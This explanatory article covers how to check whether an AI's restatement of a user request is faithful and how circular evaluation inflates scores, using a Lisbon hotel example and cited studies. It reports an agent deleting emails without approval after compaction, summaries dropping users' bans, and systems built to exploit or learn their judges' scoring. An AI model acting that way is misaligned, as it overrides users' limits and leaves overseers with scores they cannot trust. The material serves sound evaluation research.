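# How to test whether a model's restatement of a user's request is faithful without circular evaluation

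## What a restatement of a request is and when it is faithful

AI systems often put a user's request into their own words before acting on it. A restatement is a model's own wording of a request, which a person or another process then relies on. The restater is the model or component that writes it. The request includes the user's goal and any limits or preferences they gave on how to do the work. A restatement is faithful if it doesn't omit, add or change anything that affects what would satisfy the user. Checking this is harder than proofreading, partly because evaluators often take their standard of correctness from the same model or rule that produced the restatement, which makes some errors impossible to detect.

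### Where models restate requests

The clearest case is delegation, in which a model working on a large task hands parts of it to subagents, which are further model instances with separate contexts. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a subagent normally starts without the parent's conversation and receives only a written prompt from the parent. The subagent therefore depends entirely on the restatement, and it can do its job well and still return the wrong thing. For example, in tests described in *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), a question about a book reached a subagent as a question about a song.

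Long sessions also produce restatements. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the software compacts a conversation when it nears the limit. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns. The same model must then rely on that summary alone for what the user said early in the session. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, saw an agent delete emails without approval after such summaries.

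Search providers receive restatements as well. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot typically turns a question into one or more queries for outside search services. A question about the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8 might become the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". Other systems reduce a whole conversation to a statement of intent and give that to a planner, the component that breaks work into steps. This can improve the plan. *RECAP* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to book a flight to Seattle but only wants information about hotels there; a planner working from the raw conversation books the hotel too. In one of the paper's comparisons, human annotators preferred the plan made from a rewritten request in 50 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the length of the conversation, and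 the plan made from the raw conversation in 17 to 27 per cent.

In programming, the restatement may be a formal specification: a set of conditions, in code or logic, that software can check a program against. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that such specifications are the way to make AI-written code reliable, and that the bottleneck is knowing whether the specification is right. A test runner or proof checker reads the specification and enforces a wrong condition as strictly as a right one. The last kind of restatement is the read-back, which the user reads. For instance, ChatGPT's restaurant feature has users confirm the details of a reservation before they complete it. Of all these readers, only the user can compare the restatement with what the user wanted.

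### Faithfulness runs in both directions

Suppose a user writes: "Find three hotels in Lisbon for 14–17 May under €120 a night, near the conference centre if possible. Don't book anything yet."

This user would be satisfied if the assistant listed any three of perhaps dozens of hotels, in any order, with or without photographs. Many other courses of action would not satisfy the user, including giving a perfect list and then making a reservation. Let R be the set of courses of action that satisfy the request, and S the set that satisfy the restatement. The restatement is faithful when S = R, which requires both S ⊆ R and R ⊆ S. If the first condition fails, someone could follow the restatement exactly without satisfying the request. If the second fails, the restatement rules out something that would have satisfied the user.

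*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a correct specification in the same way. A specification is sound if the user intends every behaviour it admits, and complete if it admits every behaviour the user intends. Lahiri uses the two words the other way round, so it is safer to call a restatement too loose (S contains things outside R) or too strict (S leaves out parts of R).

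A check in one direction misses real errors. Lahiri discusses a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every item in the result to appear in both lists and no item to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but a program that always returns an empty list meets both conditions. Because every correct output passes, the fault can be found only by looking for wrong outputs that also pass.

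A set of acceptable options does not capture the user's preferences among them. For example, "near the conference centre if possible" ranks hotels without excluding any. A faithful restatement must also preserve this ranking, so far as the user gave one. The definition has to cover conduct as well as results, because requests can contain what Wang and colleagues call side constraints, which are instructions whose removal leaves the goal intact but changes which behaviours are acceptable or preferred. The ban on booking is a side constraint, and "yet" means that it holds until the user lifts it.

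Dropping a condition from a request makes the restatement too loose, and adding one makes it too strict. Changing a condition can do both. If May becomes June, for example, no option can satisfy both the request and the restatement. Turning a preference into a requirement makes the restatement too strict, while turning a requirement into a preference, such as restating "under €120" as "ideally under €120", makes it too loose. Dropping a preference doesn't change which options are acceptable, but it loses the user's ranking of them.

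| Version | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Suggest three Lisbon hotels for 14–17 May, each costing less than €120 per night. Being close to the conference centre is a plus but not essential. Make no reservations until the user gives the word. | The same courses of action satisfy both texts |
| Ban dropped | Find three hotels in Lisbon for 14–17 May under €120 a night, near the conference centre if possible. | Too loose: booking a room at once becomes acceptable |
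| Location required | Find three hotels in Lisbon for 14–17 May under €120 a night, near the conference centre. Don't book anything yet. | Too strict: a good hotel across town no longer qualifies |
| Star rating added | Find three four-star hotels in Lisbon for 14–17 May under €120 a night, near the conference centre if possible. Don't book anything yet. | Too strict: a three-star hotel no longer qualifies |

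The added star rating excludes hotels the user would have accepted, even though three four-star hotels under €120 would also satisfy the request. If only one such hotel has rooms left, a subagent will report failure on a task that had plenty of solutions. If three have rooms, the user gets a reasonable list and has no way of noticing that a better one existed.

The dropped ban is probably the most realistic of the three faults. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had a model extract 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions, then checked which ones the next summary kept. The summaries lost 19 per cent of the constraints overall. They lost 6.2 per cent of the statements about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of the instructions on how to work and 36.8 per cent of the instructions on what not to do or touch. The researchers hypothesise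 that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a ban. A second judge model put the overall loss at 24.5 per cent, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between kinds of instruction is about sixfold.

Any scheme that weights the parts of a request has to allow for this. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) uses similar error types to grade a model's answers, not restatements, and sorts the conditions in a query into mandatory, important and optional ones. It puts exclusions in the optional group, so "Don't book anything yet" could well count for less than the number of hotels, even though it matters more to this user.

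### Why similar wording is a poor guide

Similar wording does not show that a restatement is faithful. The simplest measure of similarity is word overlap, the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that occur in either. Compared with the Lisbon request, the faithful version scores 0.28, while the version without the ban scores 0.82, the version with the required location 0.91 and the version with the star rating 0.96. Deleting the word "Don't" from the request gives 0.95, although the remaining "book anything yet" reads, if anything, like an order to book.

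The example is fairly typical. Reversing an instruction usually changes only a word or two, whereas restating it from scratch replaces most of the words. In the test texts that Frias (2026) built for *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, natural reversals had an average word overlap of about 0.72 with the original instruction, and faithful full rewrites had about 0.06.

Embedding similarity can miss changes in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with related content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. Frias examined a deployed check that flagged rewritten instructions whose cosine similarity to the original was below 0.60. It caught none of 56 changes that broke the meaning, because all of them scored above 0.83. One that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer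 the study drug" scored 0.96. The 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, so moving the threshold would not have helped much.

The check did worse on changed quantities and weakened requirements than on negations. Frias's score is, in effect, the chance that the check places a faithful rewrite closer to the original than an unfaithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On two sets of texts, the check scored 0.43 and 0.44 for negations, and 0.16 and 0.07 for changed quantities. For "must" weakened to "should", it scored 0.13 on one set and zero on the other, meaning every weakened instruction looked closer to the original than every faithful rewrite did. These are the changes that matter in the Lisbon example, where a restatement could change the price limit or swap a requirement with a preference.

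Word overlap causes part of the problem. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine embedding set-ups told them apart fairly well, at 0.79 to 0.90, while the deployed system's set-up stayed around chance. So embeddings can carry information about whether an instruction is affirmative or negated. Real restatements aren't matched for word overlap, though, and a rule that corrected for overlap scored 0.750 on one of the deployed check's two sets of texts and 0.533, close to guessing, on the other, which came from a separate authoring session. The study is small, with ten pairs per condition, one annotator and one deployed system, so its exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The weakness is already known, and *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) addresses it under the name negation blindness. A high similarity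 score is therefore weak evidence that a restatement is faithful, and a low score is hardly evidence that it is unfaithful.

### Requests with more than one reading

Some requests have more than one meaning. Lahiri's example is "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a programmer might return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, removing every number that occurs twice. Dai and colleagues define the standard in such cases as the reading the user has in mind. That is the right target but, as they say, only the user knows it. A judge (the person or model that decides whether a restatement is faithful) who has only the text can at best say which readings the text allows.

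The Lisbon request has a milder form of the same problem. "14–17 May" most likely means three nights but could mean four, and €120 might be per room or per person. A restatement can keep the original wording or choose one reading. Choosing adds to the text, because it excludes options that another possible reading allows, but it is faithful to the user's intention if the guess was right. It seems fairer to record such cases separately than to label them faithful or unfaithful, and to reserve "unfaithful" for readings the wording doesn't allow.

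A restatement written as a formal specification must give "duplicates" a single meaning, even if the user left it open. Mitra and colleagues go further and instruct their best prompt-based rewriter to make reasonable assumptions where the user's intent is underspecified. This may well lead to better plans, which is what they measure. But the user did not state these assumptions, and a preference for the resulting plan does not show whether the user would have agreed to them.

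Background knowledge about the user makes it harder to judge whether a restatement is faithful. OpenAI's help page gives the example of a user who has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco. When the user later asks for nearby restaurants, the system may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". The city just fills in "nearby", but "vegan" narrows the search, which is harmless if the user is eating alone and less so if the dinner is for eight colleagues. An evaluator has to decide whether the request is only the message or also includes what the user said on earlier occasions, because the two choices can give opposite verdicts.

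The literal wording of a request can also conflict with its evident purpose. A free, cancellable hold on a room is arguably not a booking. If the user said "don't book" to avoid paying for the wrong hotel, a hold is fine and even helpful, but it is not fine if the user wants to decide personally before any hotel gets a name and a date. If faithfulness is defined by what would satisfy the user, purpose should prevail over wording where it is evident. But guessing at purpose can also lead a model to add requirements. The restatement that asked for four stars may have been based on an inference that conference visitors like comfort. For prohibitions, there is a case for leaning towards the stricter reading, because an unnecessary question takes the user only a moment and an unwanted reservation may cost money, though this will not suit every request.

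### Rewording by the user is a different question

Many studies test whether a model gives the same answer when the user rewords a question. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) rephrased factual questions that OpenAI's GPT-5 had answered correctly. Across three question sets and two paraphrasing models, a single rewording led to a wrong answer in 4.5 to 9.9 per cent of cases, and at least one of five rewordings did so in 11.9 to 26.0 per cent. This tests stability, and a restater could get a perfect score while being unfaithful, for example by dropping the ban on booking from each of twenty wordings of the Lisbon request.

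The two lines of research share a difficulty, since stability tests need rewordings that keep the meaning, and models usually write them. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people annotate 4,452 such paraphrases and found the quality uneven. The models sometimes deleted relevant content even when told only to switch a sentence between active and passive voice. Automatic filters agreed well with the annotators on changes to a formal style (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 91 out of 100) but poorly on changes of voice (54). Yu and colleagues relied on DeepSeek-V3 to check meaning. On one question set, it approved 65 per cent of the paraphrases from the small model Qwen2.5-3B and 96 per cent of its own.

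## How the checking rule gets into the evaluation

DeepSeek-V3 approved 96 per cent of its own paraphrases. That rate alone cannot show whether the paraphrases were good or the model overlooked the same things when checking as when writing.

An evaluation is circular when its criterion (the standard for judging a restatement) comes from the rule, model or text used to produce the restatement. This can happen in at least five ways, and one evaluation can combine several. The Lisbon request, with its ban on booking, can illustrate all of them.

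### The judge applies the restater's rule

Suppose a developer tells the restater to keep the task and leave out remarks on procedure, because conversations contain many remarks that a subagent doesn't need. The restater treats "Don't book anything yet" as procedure and drops it. The developer then asks a judge whether the restatement keeps the task. The judge finds the hotels, the dates and the price, so it passes the restatement. Both models followed their instructions, and the fault is in the rule, which neither was asked to question.

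The University of New Hampshire's *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* uses "circularity" to mean that the judging prompt closely mirrors the prompt that produced the output. It warns that the failure goes unnoticed because the scores come out high.

A judge that shares the restater's rule can overstate fidelity. Suppose 200 of 1,000 restatements are unfaithful, so true fidelity is 80 per cent. An independent judge misses 20 per cent of the unfaithful restatements and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 800 faithful ones. It flags 160 + 40 = 200 and reports 80 per cent fidelity, which is correct only because its 40 misses and 40 false alarms happen to cancel. A judge that shares the restater's rule has the same false-alarm rate but misses 90 per cent of the unfaithful restatements. It flags 20 + 40 = 60 and reports 94 per cent fidelity.

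The rule-sharing judge's individual verdicts are also misleading. Two-thirds of the restatements it flags are faithful, so a developer who reads them may decide that the judge is too harsh. But 180 of the 940 restatements it passes (19 per cent) are unfaithful, compared with 5 per cent for the independent judge.

The rule-sharing judge's score also barely changes when the restater gets better or worse. If u is the share of unfaithful restatements, the independent judge flags 0.80u + 0.05(1 − u) of all restatements, which is 0.05 + 0.75u. The rule-sharing judge flags 0.10u + 0.05(1 − u), which is 0.05 + 0.05u.

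| True fidelity | Independent judge reports | Rule-sharing judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 60% | 65% | 93% |

A restater that gets 400 requests in 1,000 wrong scores only two points below one that gets none wrong. Someone who knew both error rates could correct for this in principle, but the scores differ so little that a tiny mistake in either rate would make the corrected result badly wrong. The 90 per cent miss rate is an assumption, plausible where most errors are of a kind the rule permits, such as omitting instructions on how to work, as Salle and colleagues' summaries often did.

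A bad verdict does more harm when a system acts on it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see material the answers had to respect. On instruction following, the revised answers were worse than the originals, and the loss grew with each round. The loss persisted when the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints. The study tested answers rather than restatements, but a restater that revises after every verdict runs a similar risk. For example, the judge might advise it to cut the ban on booking as clutter.

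### The judge misreads the request in the same way

A better rule doesn't help if the judge misunderstands the request. A model might interpret "Don't book anything yet" as meaning that it should search first and book afterwards, and so restate the request as "Find three hotels in Lisbon, then book the best one". If the developer asks the same model whether this restatement respects every limit the user set, it may well answer yes, because it misinterprets the original request in the same way.

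*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents this pattern in models that judge other models' answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it agreed with them. It overstated accuracy most for models from its own provider or family.

Choosing a judge from another company should therefore help, but perhaps not enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of automated judge, the decision model, and reports correlated errors across the two kinds. TypeSafe warns that one decision model, Jev, may read scope and negation literally. Language models told to attend to both still repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. This matters here because the meaning of a request like "Don't book anything yet" depends on scope and negation. Unstated conventions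 and disagreement among the human raters could also explain some of the shared errors, and the data could not separate these causes from shared misreading.

Another possible remedy is to look for contradictions, but as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, this misses internally consistent errors that models share. An evaluator could ask a model whether the user permits a booking after the search, then whether the user forbids one. If the model answers yes to both, one of the answers must be wrong. But a model that misinterprets the request as including a booking can answer consistently under every wording of the question, and a closely related model can give the same answers.

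### The restatement becomes the standard

Some evaluations grade the final result against the restatement without ever comparing the restatement with the request. Suppose the user asked for no booking, the restatement omits this, and a subagent returns three suitable hotels and a reservation at the cheapest. The evaluation would count this as a complete success, even though the subagent did something the user had ruled out.

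In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), a model wrote formal specifications for 110 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted some programs whose postconditions (the conditions on a program's result) were wrong, weak or missing. Separate test assertions exposed these faults. In one specification, the model left out a stated requirement that the input array must not be empty. The omission did no harm because the program handled empty arrays safely, but the proof could not have revealed it.

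Tests of a checking program only help if they don't come from the same reading of the task as the program. A model might write a checking program for the Lisbon search that wrongly requires four stars, then test it on a four-star hotel at €110, which passes, and a two-star hotel at €200, which fails. Both outcomes are correct, but the two-star hotel would fail on price alone, so its rejection is no evidence that the star requirement is right. Only a cheap three-star hotel would expose the mistake, and a model that thinks the user wants four stars has no reason to include one as an example of a valid answer.

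*VerifierBench* (2026) calls this confirmatory self-testing. In eight of 16 verifiers that contained unjustified checks, the model's self-tests used only solutions that those checks already allowed, so more tests of that kind would not have helped. Another verifier treated a missing optional argument as empty when it should have used the documented default, and every test of a valid solution supplied the argument. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) warns that people easily mistake a passing test suite for proof of correctness, and concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human.

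Something similar can happen in ordinary conversation. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) took real chats in which a user was dissatisfied, had a model rewrite the user's prompt and had a chatbot answer the new version. In the strongest condition, GPT-4o rewrote the prompt, answered it and judged the result. It compared two endings to the conversation, the original prompt with its answer and the rewritten prompt with the new answer, and preferred the rewritten ending 79.6 per cent of the time. But the judge saw the new answer alongside the new prompt, so a rewrite that replaced the user's question with one that was easier to answer well could also have won.

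The researchers checked for this separately on 100 conversations. Human raters judged that 74 per cent of the rewrites strongly preserved the user's intent, 21 per cent somewhat preserved it and 5 per cent preserved it less than that. The raters were the paper's own authors and knew which prompt was the original, so the check wasn't fully independent. Most of the poor scores came from writing requests, where the rewriter had often turned an explicit or inappropriate prompt into an acceptable one and lost the user's intent. The raters also assessed the rewriter's assumptions and found no clear link between how plausible these were and whether the new answer won. The win rate is reasonable evidence of better answers, which were the study's main aim, but it doesn't measure faithfulness.

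### A model writes the checklist

A checklist judge splits a request into yes-or-no questions and answers each one. The checklist is itself a restatement of the request, so it can omit the same item as the restatement being checked. For the Lisbon request, a model might write five questions about whether the restatement includes three hotels, a location in Lisbon, the dates 14–17 May, a price under €120 a night, and a preference for being close to the conference centre. None of these questions covers the ban on booking, so a restatement that omits the ban still scores five out of five. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives a real example in which a generated checklist lacked an essential criterion and a factual error went unchecked.

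Human validation won't reveal conditions missing from a model's list if the humans grade from the same list. Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the conditions in a query and grade answers against them. People then graded 1,000 answers, but they were told to score how well each answer met the extracted conditions. Their scores were close to GPT-4o's, with a mean squared error of 0.50 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.72 for a model that gave an overall score without a list. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applies its list much as a person would, but not that the list is complete, because any condition GPT-4o missed was also missing from the human graders' list. The comparison with the overall score is also a little unfair, since only the overall judge worked without the list.

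*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on completeness. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote a checklist without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer reconciled their lists. Five automatic methods recovered 26 to 54 per cent of the human items, and 54 to 76 per cent of the items they generated matched nothing on the human lists. Seven models picked the better answer 47 to 60 per cent of the time with their own checklists and 73 to 85 per cent with the human ones. Generating more checklists, or revising them repeatedly, did not close the gap.

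These are deliberately hard cases, and the instruction only implies some of the human items, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. A model is more likely to list an explicit sentence like "Don't book anything yet", so the recovery rates probably overstate the danger for simple requests.

A checklist can include a guess as well as leave something out. One user in the *RubricBench* data asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years and gave no interest rate. The human checklist required asking for the rate. The generated one covered the arithmetic, so the judge rejected an answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3 per cent. In the Lisbon case, a checklist with an item for four stars would reward a restatement that invented the same requirement.

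Comparing several checklists from one model is a weak safeguard. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that generated checklists are consistent within a model but differ considerably between models. Generated checklists can still be useful. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that they don't always improve evaluation, but in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison all seven models did better with their own checklist than with none, and one model's score rose from 39 to 58 per cent.

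### The judge chooses the test items

Even a test with known answers can become circular if the judge helps to pick the items. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 altered versions of the Lisbon request, labels each one faithful or unfaithful, and then discards every item on which the judge disagrees with the label, assuming that those items must be ambiguous. This removes the version without the ban, because the judge wrongly accepts it, but keeps the versions with the wrong month and the extra star rating. The judge then scores 100 per cent on the remaining items. If the evaluator had instead used the judge to collect examples of faithful restatements, the version without the ban would have been labelled faithful, and a better judge would be marked wrong for flagging it.

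The screening in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) had a mild form of this weakness. A model judged whether a text and its rewrite could describe the same event or story. A person reviewed every "no" but only 16 randomly chosen "yes" verdicts, so the review could catch any wrong rejection but had little chance of finding the wrong approvals. Even if all 16 were right, the false-approval rate could be as high as 17 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The screen may still have been good enough there, because it only had to remove rewrites that had lost the subject altogether. A test of faithfulness should put more of the reviewer's time into the approvals, because that is where a circular judge's mistakes are.

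Selection can also lower scores. Zhang and colleagues favoured pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, and pairs on which model judges had reasoned badly. Several judges then scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. Those scores reflect the selection more than how well the judges would do on ordinary work.

### RECAP as a real case

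In Mitra and colleagues' RECAP study, a model rewrites a conversation for a planner. The study has some of these problems and avoids others. The instructions for its main rewriter and for the judges of the resulting plans contained similar rules.

| Subject | Instructions to the rewriter | Criteria for the plans |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Capture the user's latest intent | Reflect the user's most recent goals |
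| Extra material | Keep only necessary specifications and filter out noise | Avoid unnecessary, repetitive or fabricated steps |
| Detail | Write one concise sentence | Include every necessary step, in specific terms and a logical order |
| Limits on how to act | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A rewriter could treat "Don't book anything yet" as an unnecessary specification, and the criteria don't require judges to check for this. A judge could still object under the criteria, since a booking the user forbade is arguably an unnecessary step. More importantly, the judges read the original conversation alongside the two plans, so they could have noticed the problem.

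Most of the reported results are human judgements. Three annotators compared plans in random order without knowing which rewriter each came from. They compared the main rewriter's plans with those based on a plain summary and on the unaltered conversation. The main rewriter's plans won 31.9 per cent of these comparisons, tied 59.5 per cent and lost 8.6 per cent. This is a clear advantage, although a tie can mean either that both plans were good or that both broke the same limit.

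The human judges could also catch errors caused by the rewriter's own rule. In one conversation, a user asks to learn Python and JavaScript, then says they want to build apps. A rewriter that looks for the latest intent may produce "Build mobile and web apps", which loses the request to learn. Mitra and colleagues attribute the main rewriter's weaker results on underspecified requests to such cases. On those requests, it was not meaningfully better than the plain summary.

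The researchers then trained two more rewriters with direct preference optimisation, a method that moves a model towards outputs that won a comparison and away from those that lost. One learned from human preferences, and the other from the labels of an automated evaluator, a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on human preferences and that agreed with the human majority on 65 per cent of test comparisons. People scored both rewriters against the main one on 45 conversations held out from training. If the automated evaluator had scored the rewriter trained on its labels, the evaluation would have been directly circular.

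The human-trained rewriter won 22 comparisons, tied 13 and lost 10. The evaluator-trained rewriter won 13, tied 15 and lost 17. Its wins and losses are too close to show that training on the evaluator's labels did harm, but there is no sign of a gain, although a score from the evaluator itself might have suggested one.

Mitra and colleagues used the evaluator on the human-trained rewriter across all 750 released conversations. The rewriter won 26.8 per cent of comparisons and lost 28.7 per cent, so the advantage people had seen disappeared. The 45 conversations may have been too few, or the evaluator may miss what people liked. Either way, the evaluator did not favour the trained rewriter. But the annotators and the evaluator had the same criteria, so agreement between them can't show whether a criterion is missing.

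### Every evaluation needs a rule

A fair objection is that any evaluation has to state its rule somewhere. If a developer tells the restater to keep every limit the user set, the judge should check whether the restatement keeps every limit. Giving the judge a different rule just to make it independent would make the evaluation worse.

Sharing a rule is harmless only if the rule is right, and an evaluation can't show that it is right by applying it. Somebody has to check the rule against something that didn't come from it, such as users' verdicts on particular restatements. The rule "Keep the task, leave out remarks on procedure" would fail that check as soon as a user saw an unwanted reservation.

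Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested what happens without such a check. Judge models graded security reports on simulated computer systems. The researchers had planted the flaws in those systems, so they knew which reports were correct. With hand-written checklists, the judges passed 96 to 98 per cent of the correct reports. With model-written checklists, they passed 2 to 8 per cent, mostly because these checklists included requirements that weren't part of the task, such as advice on repairs. Changing the judge model changed the results by only a few percentage points.

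The researchers then let the model try to repair a draft checklist using test reports it wrote itself. The model compared the judge's verdicts with the ones it intended and revised the checklist after any disagreement. The verdicts matched on 71 or 72 of 72 reports in every round, but after three rounds the checklist still failed 94 per cent of the correct reports, because the model had put repair advice into the reports it meant to pass. When the researchers instead showed the model 36 reports with correct pass-or-fail labels, a single revision raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6 per cent to between 81 and 83 per cent.

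The improvement was easily lost when Asgari and colleagues asked Claude Opus to review the improved checklist without labels. Opus deleted a question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, which it considered vague, and detection of unanticipated omissions fell from 100 per cent to 25 per cent in one run and 8 per cent in another. So a validated rule needs validating again after a model has edited it. All the judges and checklist writers were Claude models and the main task was artificial, but the researchers saw the same kind of drift on two sets of texts with human labels.

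*Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026) describes outside validation for a task closer to restatement. The developers adjusted a model judge's rubric to match human judgements of rewritten texts. People tolerated changes in word order and vocabulary but penalised changes in implied intent and unsupported inferences, which is roughly what a faithfulness judge should do. Agreement with the human judgements used to adjust the rubric is no longer an independent test, so the judge needs to be tested on new examples.

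Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that model judges are structurally unsound when judge and agent work from the same assumptions, and that a stronger judge doesn't solve the problem. In their account, one model makes a claim, another model comments on it, and the system records the comment as an observation. The claim then looks better supported, although the system has gained no new information about the world.

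This argument is a good reason not to count a model's approval as outside evidence. It doesn't justify rejecting all model judges, because it assumes that the system treats generated text as observation. A judge's verdicts are better evidence when people have compared them with independent labels. With the hand-written checklists, Asgari and colleagues' main judge caught every planted flaw and passed nearly all the correct reports.

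The University of New Hampshire page recommends a similar division of work, in which people decide which pieces of information are essential and the model does the repetitive matching. For the Lisbon request, a person would write down "no reservation until the user agrees", and a model could then look for that condition in any number of restatements. The person has to decide what is essential themselves, because someone who glances at a model's draft list and approves it is likely to miss the same item the model did.

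## How much circular evaluation inflates scores

The best measurements of how much circular evaluation inflates scores come from document search and report writing. There appears to be no direct measurement for restated requests, and the closest figures come from machine translation. In search, human assessors have often graded the same output as the model judge, so researchers can measure how much the two sets of grades differ when a system has the judge built into it.

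### Re-ranking search results with the judge

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is an annual evaluation in which teams run their search systems on shared queries. In 2024, one of its tracks scored 75 systems both with human assessors and with UMBRELA, a tool that has a language model grade how relevant each passage is. The two methods ranked the systems similarly, and some researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace the assessors. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) simulated what would happen if every team also used UMBRELA inside its own system. They sorted each system's passages by UMBRELA's grades, scored the new order with the same grades, and compared the resulting ranking of systems with the human one.

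They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

| Systems compared | Tau before re-ranking | Tau after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

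Among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs that the judge and the humans ranked in opposite orders rose from 8 to 18 per cent. Among the top five, they disagreed on seven of the ten pairs, but this figure is the least certain because it rests on so few pairs and on human grades for only 27 queries. Agreement near the top was also mediocre before any re-ranking, so circularity can't explain all of the disagreement there.

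The scores themselves changed more. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering, the judge scored twelve re-ranked systems above 0.95, but they scored between 0.68 and 0.72 when graded by humans. Someone who saw only the judge's scores would think the task was nearly solved.

This simulation is close to a worst case, because the systems had the judge's exact grades. But a team can get some of the same inflation by guessing the grades. Clarke's team entered a run in the 2024 track designed to exploit the automatic scoring. The team pooled passages from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o sort them using a published grading prompt. The run ranked fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human assessment.

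Re-ranking passages with UMBRELA also consistently improved the systems according to the human grades. In another of the team's entries, re-ranking the track's baseline run with a model moved it from ninth to fourth place by human assessment, and from seventh to third by UMBRELA. Building a judge into a system can therefore improve the system even when the judge's score for it is unreliable.

### Giving a system the judge's prompts or its answer key

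*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two things that a system might learn about its judge. The study used 19 report requests from TREC 2024, each with a title, a problem statement and the requester's background. For each request, assessors read the relevant documents and wrote an answer key, typically 10 to 20 factual questions with correct answers, without help from a language model. The judge, a set of prompts for Llama 3.3 70B, checked whether each sentence of a report contained facts on the key and whether the cited document supported the sentence.

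The system under test, Crucible, works in a similar way. It writes its own list of questions, finds passages that answer them and assembles the answers into a cited report. The researchers first let Crucible run the judge's checks on its draft sentences and discard any that failed. At this stage, Crucible had its own questions but not the answer key.

| Measure | Version of Crucible | Short reports | Medium | Long |
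|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citations that support their sentence | Unmodified | 0.902 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
| | With the judge's citation check | 0.973 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| Key facts per sentence | Unmodified | 0.448 | 0.124 | 0.030 |
| | With the judge's check for facts | 0.457 | 0.131 | 0.051 |

The gains were small where Crucible already did well, and larger in long reports, which had more weak sentences to discard. In a separate condition, the researchers replaced Crucible's questions with the answer key. The share of the key that its reports covered rose by 42 to 65 per cent in relative terms, and the share of sentences containing a key fact rose by 21 to 25 per cent. The exact figures are provisional because a bug had removed an instruction from Crucible's extraction prompts, and the researchers put updated results in an online appendix.

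It is less clear how much of this is inflation, because a report written from the answer key does contain more of what the assessors wanted. But the score no longer measures whether the system could have worked out what they wanted by itself. Similarly, a restater that could see "no reservation until the user agrees" on an answer key would keep the ban on booking. Its restatement of the Lisbon request would be faithful, but its score would not indicate how it would handle the next request.

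There is little human evidence for the judge's prompts. The researchers compared two reports on one topic and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts, although one of them trusted the citations more in the report that had used the prompts and the key.

*HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025*, by Dietz, Li and colleagues, describes the same group's Crucible entry. On one track, a model judge scored citation support at 0.778 for the run without the citation check and between 0.881 and 0.973 for the nine runs with it. On another track, human assessors scored three Crucible runs with filtered citations at 0.585, 0.686 and 0.798. Subtracting one set of scores from the other would be misleading, because the tracks used different documents and measures and the assessors graded no unfiltered run. Still, the human scores varied widely between variants of the system, while the judge's scores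 for four closely related variants ranged only from 0.912 to 0.925.

### When the judge is related to the writer

A system can also learn a judge's preferences through training, even if its developers don't know the prompts or the key. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare the copies' answers head to head.

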